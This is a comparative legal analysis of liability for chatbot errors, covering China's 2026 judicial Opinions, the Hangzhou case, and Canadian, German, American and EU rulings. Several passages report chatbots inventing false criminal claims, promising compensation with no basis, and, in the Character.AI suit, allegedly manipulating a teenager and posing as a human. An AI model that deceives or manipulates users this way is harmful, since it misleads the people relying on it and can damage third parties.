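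| A user's ability to foresee and control the harm when he infringes someone's rights through AI | None, since Liang had not infringed anyone's rights |

The fifth row shows the most useful difference for claimants. The Hangzhou court asked whether the company had used techniques common in the industry, whereas Article 3 focuses on what was technically possible. If every provider leaves web search off to save money, a claimant can now argue that switching it on was possible and would have prevented the error. The court still weighs the factors together, so a provider doesn't have to do everything possible, but common practice should no longer be enough by itself to excuse it.

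The last factor concerns users who harm other people, such as a blogger who publishes an AI-written falsehood. It does not address whether a misled user should have checked an answer, so a provider that wants to blame the user for trusting its chatbot still has to rely on the Code's rule on contributory fault.

Article 3's list does not include the interests of the industry. The top court had already used those interests to justify fault liability, and leaving them off the list reduces the danger that judges will count them again when they set the standard of care. Judges could still do so, because the list is open-ended and Article 2 calls for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that tolerates failure. But the People's Court Daily reports that members of the judicial committee, the body within the top court that reviewed the draft, thought judges should restrain companies' urge for profit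 and make them take more responsibility for safety. A judge could find support here for either a lenient or a strict standard.

Article 2 also requires courts to distinguish between general-purpose and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, because their risks and the degree of control over them differ. This supports the Hangzhou court's decision to hold a general chatbot to a lower standard of care than a medical app. Sun Haoliang, the law professor who contrasted generative AI with self-driving cars in the Legal Daily, adds that even high-risk medical and financial services remain under fault liability, though their providers owe more care. A patient misled by a medical chatbot would therefore have an easier case than Liang, but would still have to prove that the provider was at fault.

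Article 3 gives its factors no weights, so two judges could consider them all and reach opposite results on the same facts. The dynamic systems theory that the Hangzhou court used has the same weakness. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, considers the Opinions far more useful than guidance from individual cases, but writes in the Guangming Daily's *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the standard for finding fault still needs to be more workable. The Hangzhou ruling remains worth reading, even though nobody has to follow it, because it attaches a result to a particular set of precautions.

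### How much survives of the line between product and service

The Hangzhou court had classed the chatbot as a service. According to the top court's introduction, the Opinions clarify, among other things, the definition of an AI product and the test for a defect.

Sun bases his reading on the contrast between self-driving cars and generative AI. On this reading, product liability applies to AI embodied in physical goods, while fault liability applies in principle to systems that mainly output information. If Sun is right, the Hangzhou court's result still stands, and on a better ground than the one the court gave, because the kind of harm a system can do is a sensible reason for choosing a liability rule.

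The rules fit the court's result better than its reasoning. Sun explains that when judges decide whether an AI product is defective, they consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself, and how much control the user has over it. A system can therefore be a product even though it changes after sale and its maker cannot foresee everything it will do. The Hangzhou court had treated unpredictable output as a reason not to call the chatbot a product.

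Mixed cases are still difficult. Suppose a car's built-in voice assistant, which runs on a language model, tells the driver that the car will brake for cyclists by itself. The car does not brake, and the driver hits a cyclist. A court could reasonably treat the assistant's answer as part of the product, much like an error in the manual, because it came with the car and concerned how to use it. If the driver had asked a chatbot on his phone, its provider would be liable only if it was at fault. Under the Opinions' rule for driver assistance, the driver and the car's maker or seller would share responsibility. Shen explains that each pays according to its own share, or equally if a court cannot separate the shares.

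The Chinese law article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that a product does not have to be a physical thing, that AI output may itself become a product, and that lawyers should separate products from services by type. It recommends drafting an AI law and revising the Product Quality Law at the same time. The Opinions only guide courts in applying existing statutes, so the legislature could still classify chatbots as products.

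The Opinions also affect whom a user can sue when an app runs on someone else's model. Under their section on intellectual property, a person who releases free, open-source code and explains its functions and safety risks may escape liability for infringement. Shen defends this rule, arguing that such a person cannot control what others build with the code. A user of an app built on a free model may therefore have to sue the app's operator. The company in Liang's case developed and ran its own model, so the distinction between developer and operator made no difference there.

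### The notice rule

Article 7 applies when a generative AI automatically produces content that infringes someone's personality rights. If that person notifies the provider and the provider does not take necessary measures in time, such as stopping the AI from generating the content, the provider is liable for the resulting harm. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity.

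The article separately makes users liable for the harm if they deliberately induce a model to generate infringing content, for example by entering a prompt designed to produce a libel. The provider may also be liable if, after receiving a notice, it neither stops the content nor blocks the instructions that produce it.

Both parts are based on Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which lawmakers wrote for websites that host other people's posts. The victim of a libellous post sends the website a link, and the website protects itself by taking the post down promptly. Sun points out that this does not fit a chatbot, because the falsehood does not exist until the model generates it and there may be no link to send. In his reading, a notice to an AI provider needs no web address, and the remedy is to prevent the model from generating the content rather than to delete it.

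Preventing a false answer from recurring is harder than deleting a post, because a model that has falsely linked a man to a crime may do so again in different words. The provider can filter answers that combine his name with criminal terms, remove a misleading page from the sources its search uses, or refuse all questions about him. Refusal is the easiest and most reliable method, but it can also harm him.

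It could also suppress true statements. When a website removes a post, its author can object and supply evidence that the post was accurate, but an automatically generated statement has no author with a reason to defend it. A businessman with a real fraud conviction could send a misleading notice, and a cautious provider might block the subject without looking closely. The requirement of preliminary evidence offers some protection, as does the Code's rule that anyone whose mistaken notice causes harm is liable for it.

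The wording also leaves the amount of damages uncertain. Under Article 1195, a website that ignores a notice is liable only for the additional harm that follows. Article 7's rule on automatically generated content refers to the harm caused, without that limit. Suppose a lawyer loses a ¥50,000 contract because of a false answer, notifies the provider, and loses a second contract worth ¥30,000 when the answer stays up. The provider would owe ¥30,000 if courts apply the limit to Article 7, and possibly ¥80,000 if they do not. The smaller figure fits a notice rule better, since the provider's failure to act caused only the second loss.

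Article 8 explains how courts should use an existing remedy, the personality rights injunction, in urgent cases. Si Yanli, a deputy head of the top court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face AI has put into fake sexual material. The court can order the user to stop and the AI provider to take measures before the damage spreads, the China Youth Daily reports. The applicant needs evidence that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair.

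### Obvious infringements without a notice

A notice rule could reward a provider for ignoring infringement. The judicial committee discussed this problem and, according to the People's Court Daily, concluded that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility, and that courts may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code where a provider ignores an obvious likelihood of infringement.

Article 1197 makes an online service liable together with its user if it knew or should have known that the user was infringing someone's rights and did not take necessary measures. Chinese lawyers call this the red flag rule, because the infringement is as conspicuous as a red flag. The Opinions contain no separate provision on it. Members of the drafting group explained the point in an accompanying article on understanding and applying the Opinions, and their explanation has even less formal authority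 than the Opinions.

The rule works well for content that users deliberately induce. If thousands of users share a prompt that makes an image generator undress a named actress, the provider should notice without hearing from her. The rule is harder to apply to hallucinations, because Article 1197 assumes that a user has infringed someone's rights. If a model answers an innocent question with a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, no user has done so, and a court would have to extend the article by analogy. The court would also have to decide what was obvious to the provider. A single false answer among millions would not be obvious, but a provider may know that its system often confuses people who share a name.

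### Does a provider have to act before anyone complains?

The Hangzhou court imposed a strict duty to screen out prohibited content. Cheng Xiao's comment on the case suggested that a provider breaches this duty as soon as such content appears. If so, a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone. Under Article 7, the same provider seems not to be at fault until the victim complains.

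The disagreement is about whose statement the output is. The drafters considered infringement by generative AI highly similar to ordinary online infringement, and concluded that courts could extend the websites' safe harbour to AI providers by analogy. Cheng regards the output as the provider's own conduct. Xu Minchuan, commenting on the Baidu case, argued that a company whose system writes the falsehood cannot use the safe harbour. Sun accepts the extension because the top court has adapted the old rule to the moment when the AI generates the output.

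Cheng and Xu have the better argument on the facts. A website that hosts a libel did not write it, and the victim can sue the person who did. With a hallucination, the provider's system is the only source of the falsehood. The practical argument for a notice rule is that a provider cannot verify every statement about every person in advance, while the victim knows at once that a statement about him is false.

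Article 7 can be read in a way that respects both points. It makes a provider liable if it ignores a notice, but does not exclude liability where nobody has sent one. Article 3 would then govern the period before the notice, and the victim would have to prove that the provider had neglected a reasonable precaution. This reading gives some purpose to Article 3's factor on measures to prevent infringement, which would otherwise matter little for defamation. Fang's summary also supports it, since he describes responsibility as depending on each party's technical control and degree of fault. But Article 7's heading calls for prudence in finding providers liable, and the drafters referred to a safe harbour, which suggests that they expected a provider to be safe from liability until someone complained.

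Either way, Cheng's comment that prohibited content is enough to prove fault is now hard to defend in personality rights cases. His later paper, which treats review as a duty to make proper efforts, fits the Opinions much better. The Hangzhou court's strict duty may still apply to content outside Article 7, such as instructions for making a poison. Regulators can also enforce the Interim Measures whatever the courts decide about damages.

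### Users who lose money

Article 7 covers only personality rights, though press reports make it sound wider. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes providers as liable if they fail to act on notice of content that infringes "a person's rights". A false answer about a campus, a deadline or a share price normally doesn't infringe personality rights, so Liang could not have used Article 7 even if he had complained to the company and not just to its chatbot. A user who loses money still depends on Article 3 and has to prove fault, loss and causation.

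The Opinions help such a user with evidence. Sun explains that the court may investigate or order evidence to be preserved when a party cannot obtain it for objective reasons, and that courts should use technical experts to establish the facts. If a provider refuses without good reason to produce electronic data it controls, the court may presume in the user's favour. When a party submits AI-generated content, judges should consider how the prompt was worded and whether repeated tests give consistent results. Failure to reproduce a hallucination does not show that the user invented it, because a false answer that appears once in fifty attempts will usually not reappear in court.

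The rules give copyright owners more help. Once an owner shows that an AI generated something substantially similar to the protected work, a developer that denies infringement has to produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, who heads the top court's intellectual property division, justified this by saying that the technology is complex and opaque, which keeps the evidence out of other people's reach. A misled user has the same difficulty finding out whether an app searched before it answered, but the developer's duty to explain its model is part of the copyright rules. The user would have to rely on the presumption against a provider that withholds its records.

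A complaint can still matter even when Article 7 does not apply. Suppose a college writes to a provider on 20 June that its app is giving applicants the wrong deadline, and encloses the official notice. The provider does nothing, and on 29 June an applicant receives the same wrong date and misses the real deadline. The college's letter does not trigger the notice rule, since no personality right is involved. But it shows that the provider knew of a specific error, had the correct information and could have fixed it before the applicant asked. Under Article 3's factors, that would be much stronger evidence of fault than anything Liang had.

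## How would courts outside China treat the same promise and the same error?

Liang would probably have lost in Canada, Germany and the United States too, and the European Union's new product liability rules would not have helped him. Foreign courts have been readier than the Hangzhou court to treat a chatbot's words as the company's own, but a claimant generally still has to show that he relied on those words and lost something as a result. No foreign court has considered Liang's facts, so these conclusions are inferred from the published rules.

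### The airline that had to pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal quotes the reply in its small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

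Moffatt booked two one-way flights, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

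Rivers treated the reply as negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing it as a promise. Under this tort, someone who makes a careless and untrue statement must pay for the loss it causes, if the claimant proves five things.

| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | Liang, on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was dealing with a customer | Arguable, since he was a registered user |
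| An untrue or misleading statement | The refund rule did not exist | The campus did not exist, and the company had no intention of paying ¥100,000 |
| Carelessness | The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate | Doubtful for the campus, more plausible for the promise |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt booked last-minute flights because of the answer | He rejected the answer about the campus, and his only known response to the promise was to sue |
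| A resulting loss | C$650.88 | None proved |

Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The Hangzhou company was in a better position because it had told users to check its answers, and because the authoritative source was a college's website rather than its own. An airline also decides its own refund rules, so customers have good reason to believe what it publishes about them, whereas the company behind Liang's chatbot had no special knowledge of colleges in Yunnan.

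The ¥100,000 promise is closer to Moffatt's case because it concerned the company's own business. But Liang had no good reason to believe it and lost nothing by believing it.

Even if he had won, he would not have received ¥100,000. Damages for negligent misrepresentation put the claimant in the position he would have been in without the false statement. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, and Rivers accepted this figure because the airline offered no evidence of a different one. After adding taxes and fees to that fare, he ordered the airline to pay the difference between the total and what Moffatt had paid, which he put at C$650.88. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the award came to C$812.02. The individual prices in the decision add up to a difference of C$670.88, so Moffatt seems to have received C$20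 too little because of two C$10 errors.

Rivers's method of calculating damages is also open to question. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so a stricter calculation would have compared the price paid with the flights' market value. Rivers used the bereavement fare as the market value, which gave Moffatt about as much as enforcing the promise would have. In Liang's case, compensating the loss and enforcing the promise would give very different sums, because he proved no loss.

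The decision carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada relied on terms in its fare contract without producing them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. He also expected many similar cases to follow.

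### Whose statement is it?

A German appeal court has since examined the same kind of defence more thoroughly. The case concerned Aesthetify, a company that offers minor cosmetic treatments and whose managing directors are two social media doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", and offered an appointment each time. Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, the last two titles do not exist, and the website itself had never made such a claim.

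The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has put the judgment online. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen the error, since an outside firm had trained it only on correct text from the website. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. It reasoned that a business can act through software, and relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a program that drafted contracts from customers' answers. Although no human had decided on each reply, the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit what it did.

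The judges treated Aesthetify's fix as proof of that control. After the association's warning letter, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The Hangzhou Internet Court had drawn a similar inference against the platform in the Ultraman case.

Under this reasoning, the chatbot's promise to Liang would probably count as the company's own conduct. A filter on offers of money should be no harder to build than Aesthetify's filter. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, looked for evidence that the company had used its model to convey an intention to pay compensation, and found none.

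However, responsibility for a misleading statement does not oblige a company to make the statement true. The Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded the association €260 for its warning letter, but no patient received any money. A German consumer association might therefore have obtained an order against a company whose chatbot offers compensation the company will not pay. Since 2022 German law has also let consumers claim damages if a careless or deliberate unfair practice led them to make a business decision they would not otherwise have made. Liang could not show such a decision, so he would have won nothing for himself.

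The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care, because people considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, health calls for strict standards, and the company could easily have installed the filter before launch. The judges did not decide what would apply if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question. That matters much more for the chatbot's promise to Liang, which came out of a quarrel, than for its answer to his neutral question about admissions.

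DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of "effectively" strict liability for chatbots on companies' own websites. This overstates the Canadian decision, since Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless. It fits the German one better, but German courts do not normally require fault to order a company to stop a misleading practice anyway. The Hamm judgment was also not final in June 2026. The court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

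DLA Piper found no similar American decision by June 2026, but it describes a 2025 California statute, AB 316, that would apply to part of the defence. Under the statute, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the claimant was partly at fault. In California, the company Liang sued could not have argued that the model acted by itself, but it could still have argued that the answer did not affect his choice of college.

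### False statements about other people

Aesthetify's chatbot promoted the business that ran it. Two other German rulings concern general AI services, which resemble Liang's chatbot more closely.

A publishing group and its subsidiary sued Google in Munich over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. They said that in January 2026 a search for the company's name together with the German word for a scam produced a summary that linked it to fraud, subscription traps and frequent name changes. They argued that the system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search, much as Li Xiaoliang said Baidu had suggested the question about his prison sentence.

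The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. By their account, a similar summary appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. In court, Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only after someone showed it an obvious infringement.

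The regional court disagreed. In its judgment of 28 May, it held that the summaries were Google's own content and that the protections in EU law for hosts and search engines did not apply (LG München I, 2026). It prohibited most of the statements and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

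The Munich court thus rejected the comparison with hosting websites that the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions accept. Under its approach, the operator can be responsible even if the victim has not sent a notice. However, the court only ordered Google to stop, and a rule for awarding damages could reasonably require more.

A Hamburg court reached a similar result after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, falsely stated that a German association received government funding. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a brief entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the operator is liable if the false statement is publicly accessible.

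These rulings would not have helped Liang. His conversation was private, as far as anyone knows, and the false answer was not about him. The college could in theory have complained, but a false claim that it has another campus is unlikely to damage its reputation.

### What warnings are worth

An American judge gave warnings much more weight. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT's first reply was that it could not open the link. After further requests, it generated a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, which contained no such accusation against him. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

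Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025, without a trial. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, separates her reasons into three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users of errors, the output contained warnings and contradictions, and Riehl did not in fact believe it.
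- **Fault.** Walters produced no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI had been negligent. Because he was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce hallucinations ruled that out.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the statements had not harmed him.

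Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. She also cited OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a correction.

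The Georgia ruling closely resembles the Hangzhou judgment. Both courts pointed to warnings and to the company's technical efforts, and both found no harm. In each case, the person who received the false answer quickly recognized that it was false. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for privacy professionals, Cai compares these two cases with two others and asks whether providers must eliminate hallucinations or only take reasonable steps against them, which was enough in both Georgia and Hangzhou.

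The standard of care has the same weakness in both places. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* treats Walters's case as bogus but warns that a reference to industry standards raises expensive questions of fact, such as whether the defendant should have adopted a newer technique that works better than the usual ones. Cason did not need to answer such questions because Walters had offered no evidence of negligence.

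Liang could not have sued for defamation in Georgia, because the chatbot had written nothing damaging about him. An ordinary negligence claim would also have been difficult, because American courts, like others, are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss. Many American courts allow negligent misrepresentation claims against businesses that supply information for others to act on, and an app for looking things up might fit that description. Liang would still have had to prove justified reliance, and his own corrections to the chatbot would have been the best evidence against him.

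The German courts took a different view of what users believe. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew they should not trust AI blindly. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the judges rejected this because the summary was a self-contained statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges in Hamm knew of no general experience showing that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted it.

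In experiments, general warnings have done little to change what people do with AI advice, which supports the German judges more than Cason. But they disagreed partly because Cason was considering one journalist, who had seen the warnings and did not believe the output, while the German judges had to consider everyone who might read the answer. Liang resembles the journalist, so he would have had trouble winning damages even from a judge who gave the company's warnings no weight.

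### American cases since Walters

Lambert points out that Walters's case leaves several questions open, including what happens if readers believe the output or the company ignores a complaint. Later lawsuits raise both questions.

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales. Wolf River alleges that customers ended their contracts after reading this, the sort of concrete loss that Walters and Liang lacked. In October 2025 the parties were still disputing whether a state or federal court should hear the case.

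Google has since failed to end two other defamation suits at an early stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to end the activist Robby Starbuck's suit on 24 July 2026. Starbuck had already settled a similar suit against Meta. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a claim go ahead from James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story was dramatised in a television series. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women, and that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and the allegations remain unproven.

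Neither ruling decides whether Google is liable, but both show that an American company cannot count on Walters's case to end every lawsuit over a hallucination before the evidence comes out. Keene's allegation that Google kept publishing after a complaint is particularly important, because a company that knows a specific statement is false cannot easily rely on a general warning about errors.

Starbuck's suit also includes a theory for proving actual malice that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls "sensational." The theory apparently uses the chatbot's own output as evidence against Google. A court should be careful with such evidence, because a model can generate a false confession about what its maker knew just as easily as Liang's chatbot generated a promise of ¥100,000 with no basis in company policy.

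Liang would gain little from these cases, because the false answer was not about him and he is not reported to have complained to the company before he sued.

### Software as a product in Europe

The biggest difference between foreign law and the Hangzhou court's approach is in product liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must write into their own law, expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. It would therefore not have covered the app Liang used in June 2025, even if he had lived in Europe.

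Much of the argument in Hangzhou would be irrelevant in a later case. Under the recitals of the European Union's directive, the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer, whether the software runs on the user's device or on a remote server. It makes no difference whether the user pays. The manufacturer is liable, even without fault, for damage caused by a defect, meaning a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. It cannot exclude this liability by contract or make an otherwise defective product safe by adding a warning.

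The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut either presumption. As in China, the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. But the directive also takes account of scientific knowledge available while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, a rule that suits an online model that its developer keeps updating.

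Liang would still have lost, because the directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used only for professional purposes;
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Once one of these has happened, the injured person can recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages. Pure economic loss is not grounds for a claim. The list does not include a missed chance to apply to a college or the cost of checking an answer.

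The directive's recitals create a further difficulty for anyone injured by a false answer, because they state that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. A provider could argue that its chatbot's answer is information, like a sentence in a book. The injured user could reply that an e-book's text exists before anyone opens it, whereas a chatbot's answer results from running the software, and that the recitals expressly mention damage caused by software's "execution". The user has the better argument where a design choice made dangerous answers likely. If the only complaint is that one sentence was wrong, the comparison with a book is harder to dismiss.

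### The Character.AI case

A federal court in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and the developer of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with the chatbot, and that the app was designed to manipulate users and misrepresented itself as a real person. Her claims included strict liability for a defective design. The developer argued that product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

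Judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Dai and colleagues compare the ruling with American litigation over social media addiction, in which companies had also argued that they provided services. In both, the judges looked at how the design worked rather than whether software in general could be a product.

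Conway ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. The case later settled confidentially, according to swspeech.pages.dev, an anonymous website about the litigation, so it produced no final judgment on those questions.

Liang could have argued that the app was badly designed because it answered factual questions without searching, or because it defended its answers without checking them. That would have been more promising than complaining about the sentence that named the campus, but American product liability generally requires an injury or damage to other property, and he had suffered neither.

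A user injured by following a chatbot's advice to mix two cleaning products would have a much better chance. In Europe, or before a judge who followed Conway, he could argue that the app was defective because it had no safeguard against such advice, and he would not have to prove carelessness, as he would in Hangzhou. He would do better to base his case on the missing safeguard, since a provider could defend the advice itself as mere information or expression.
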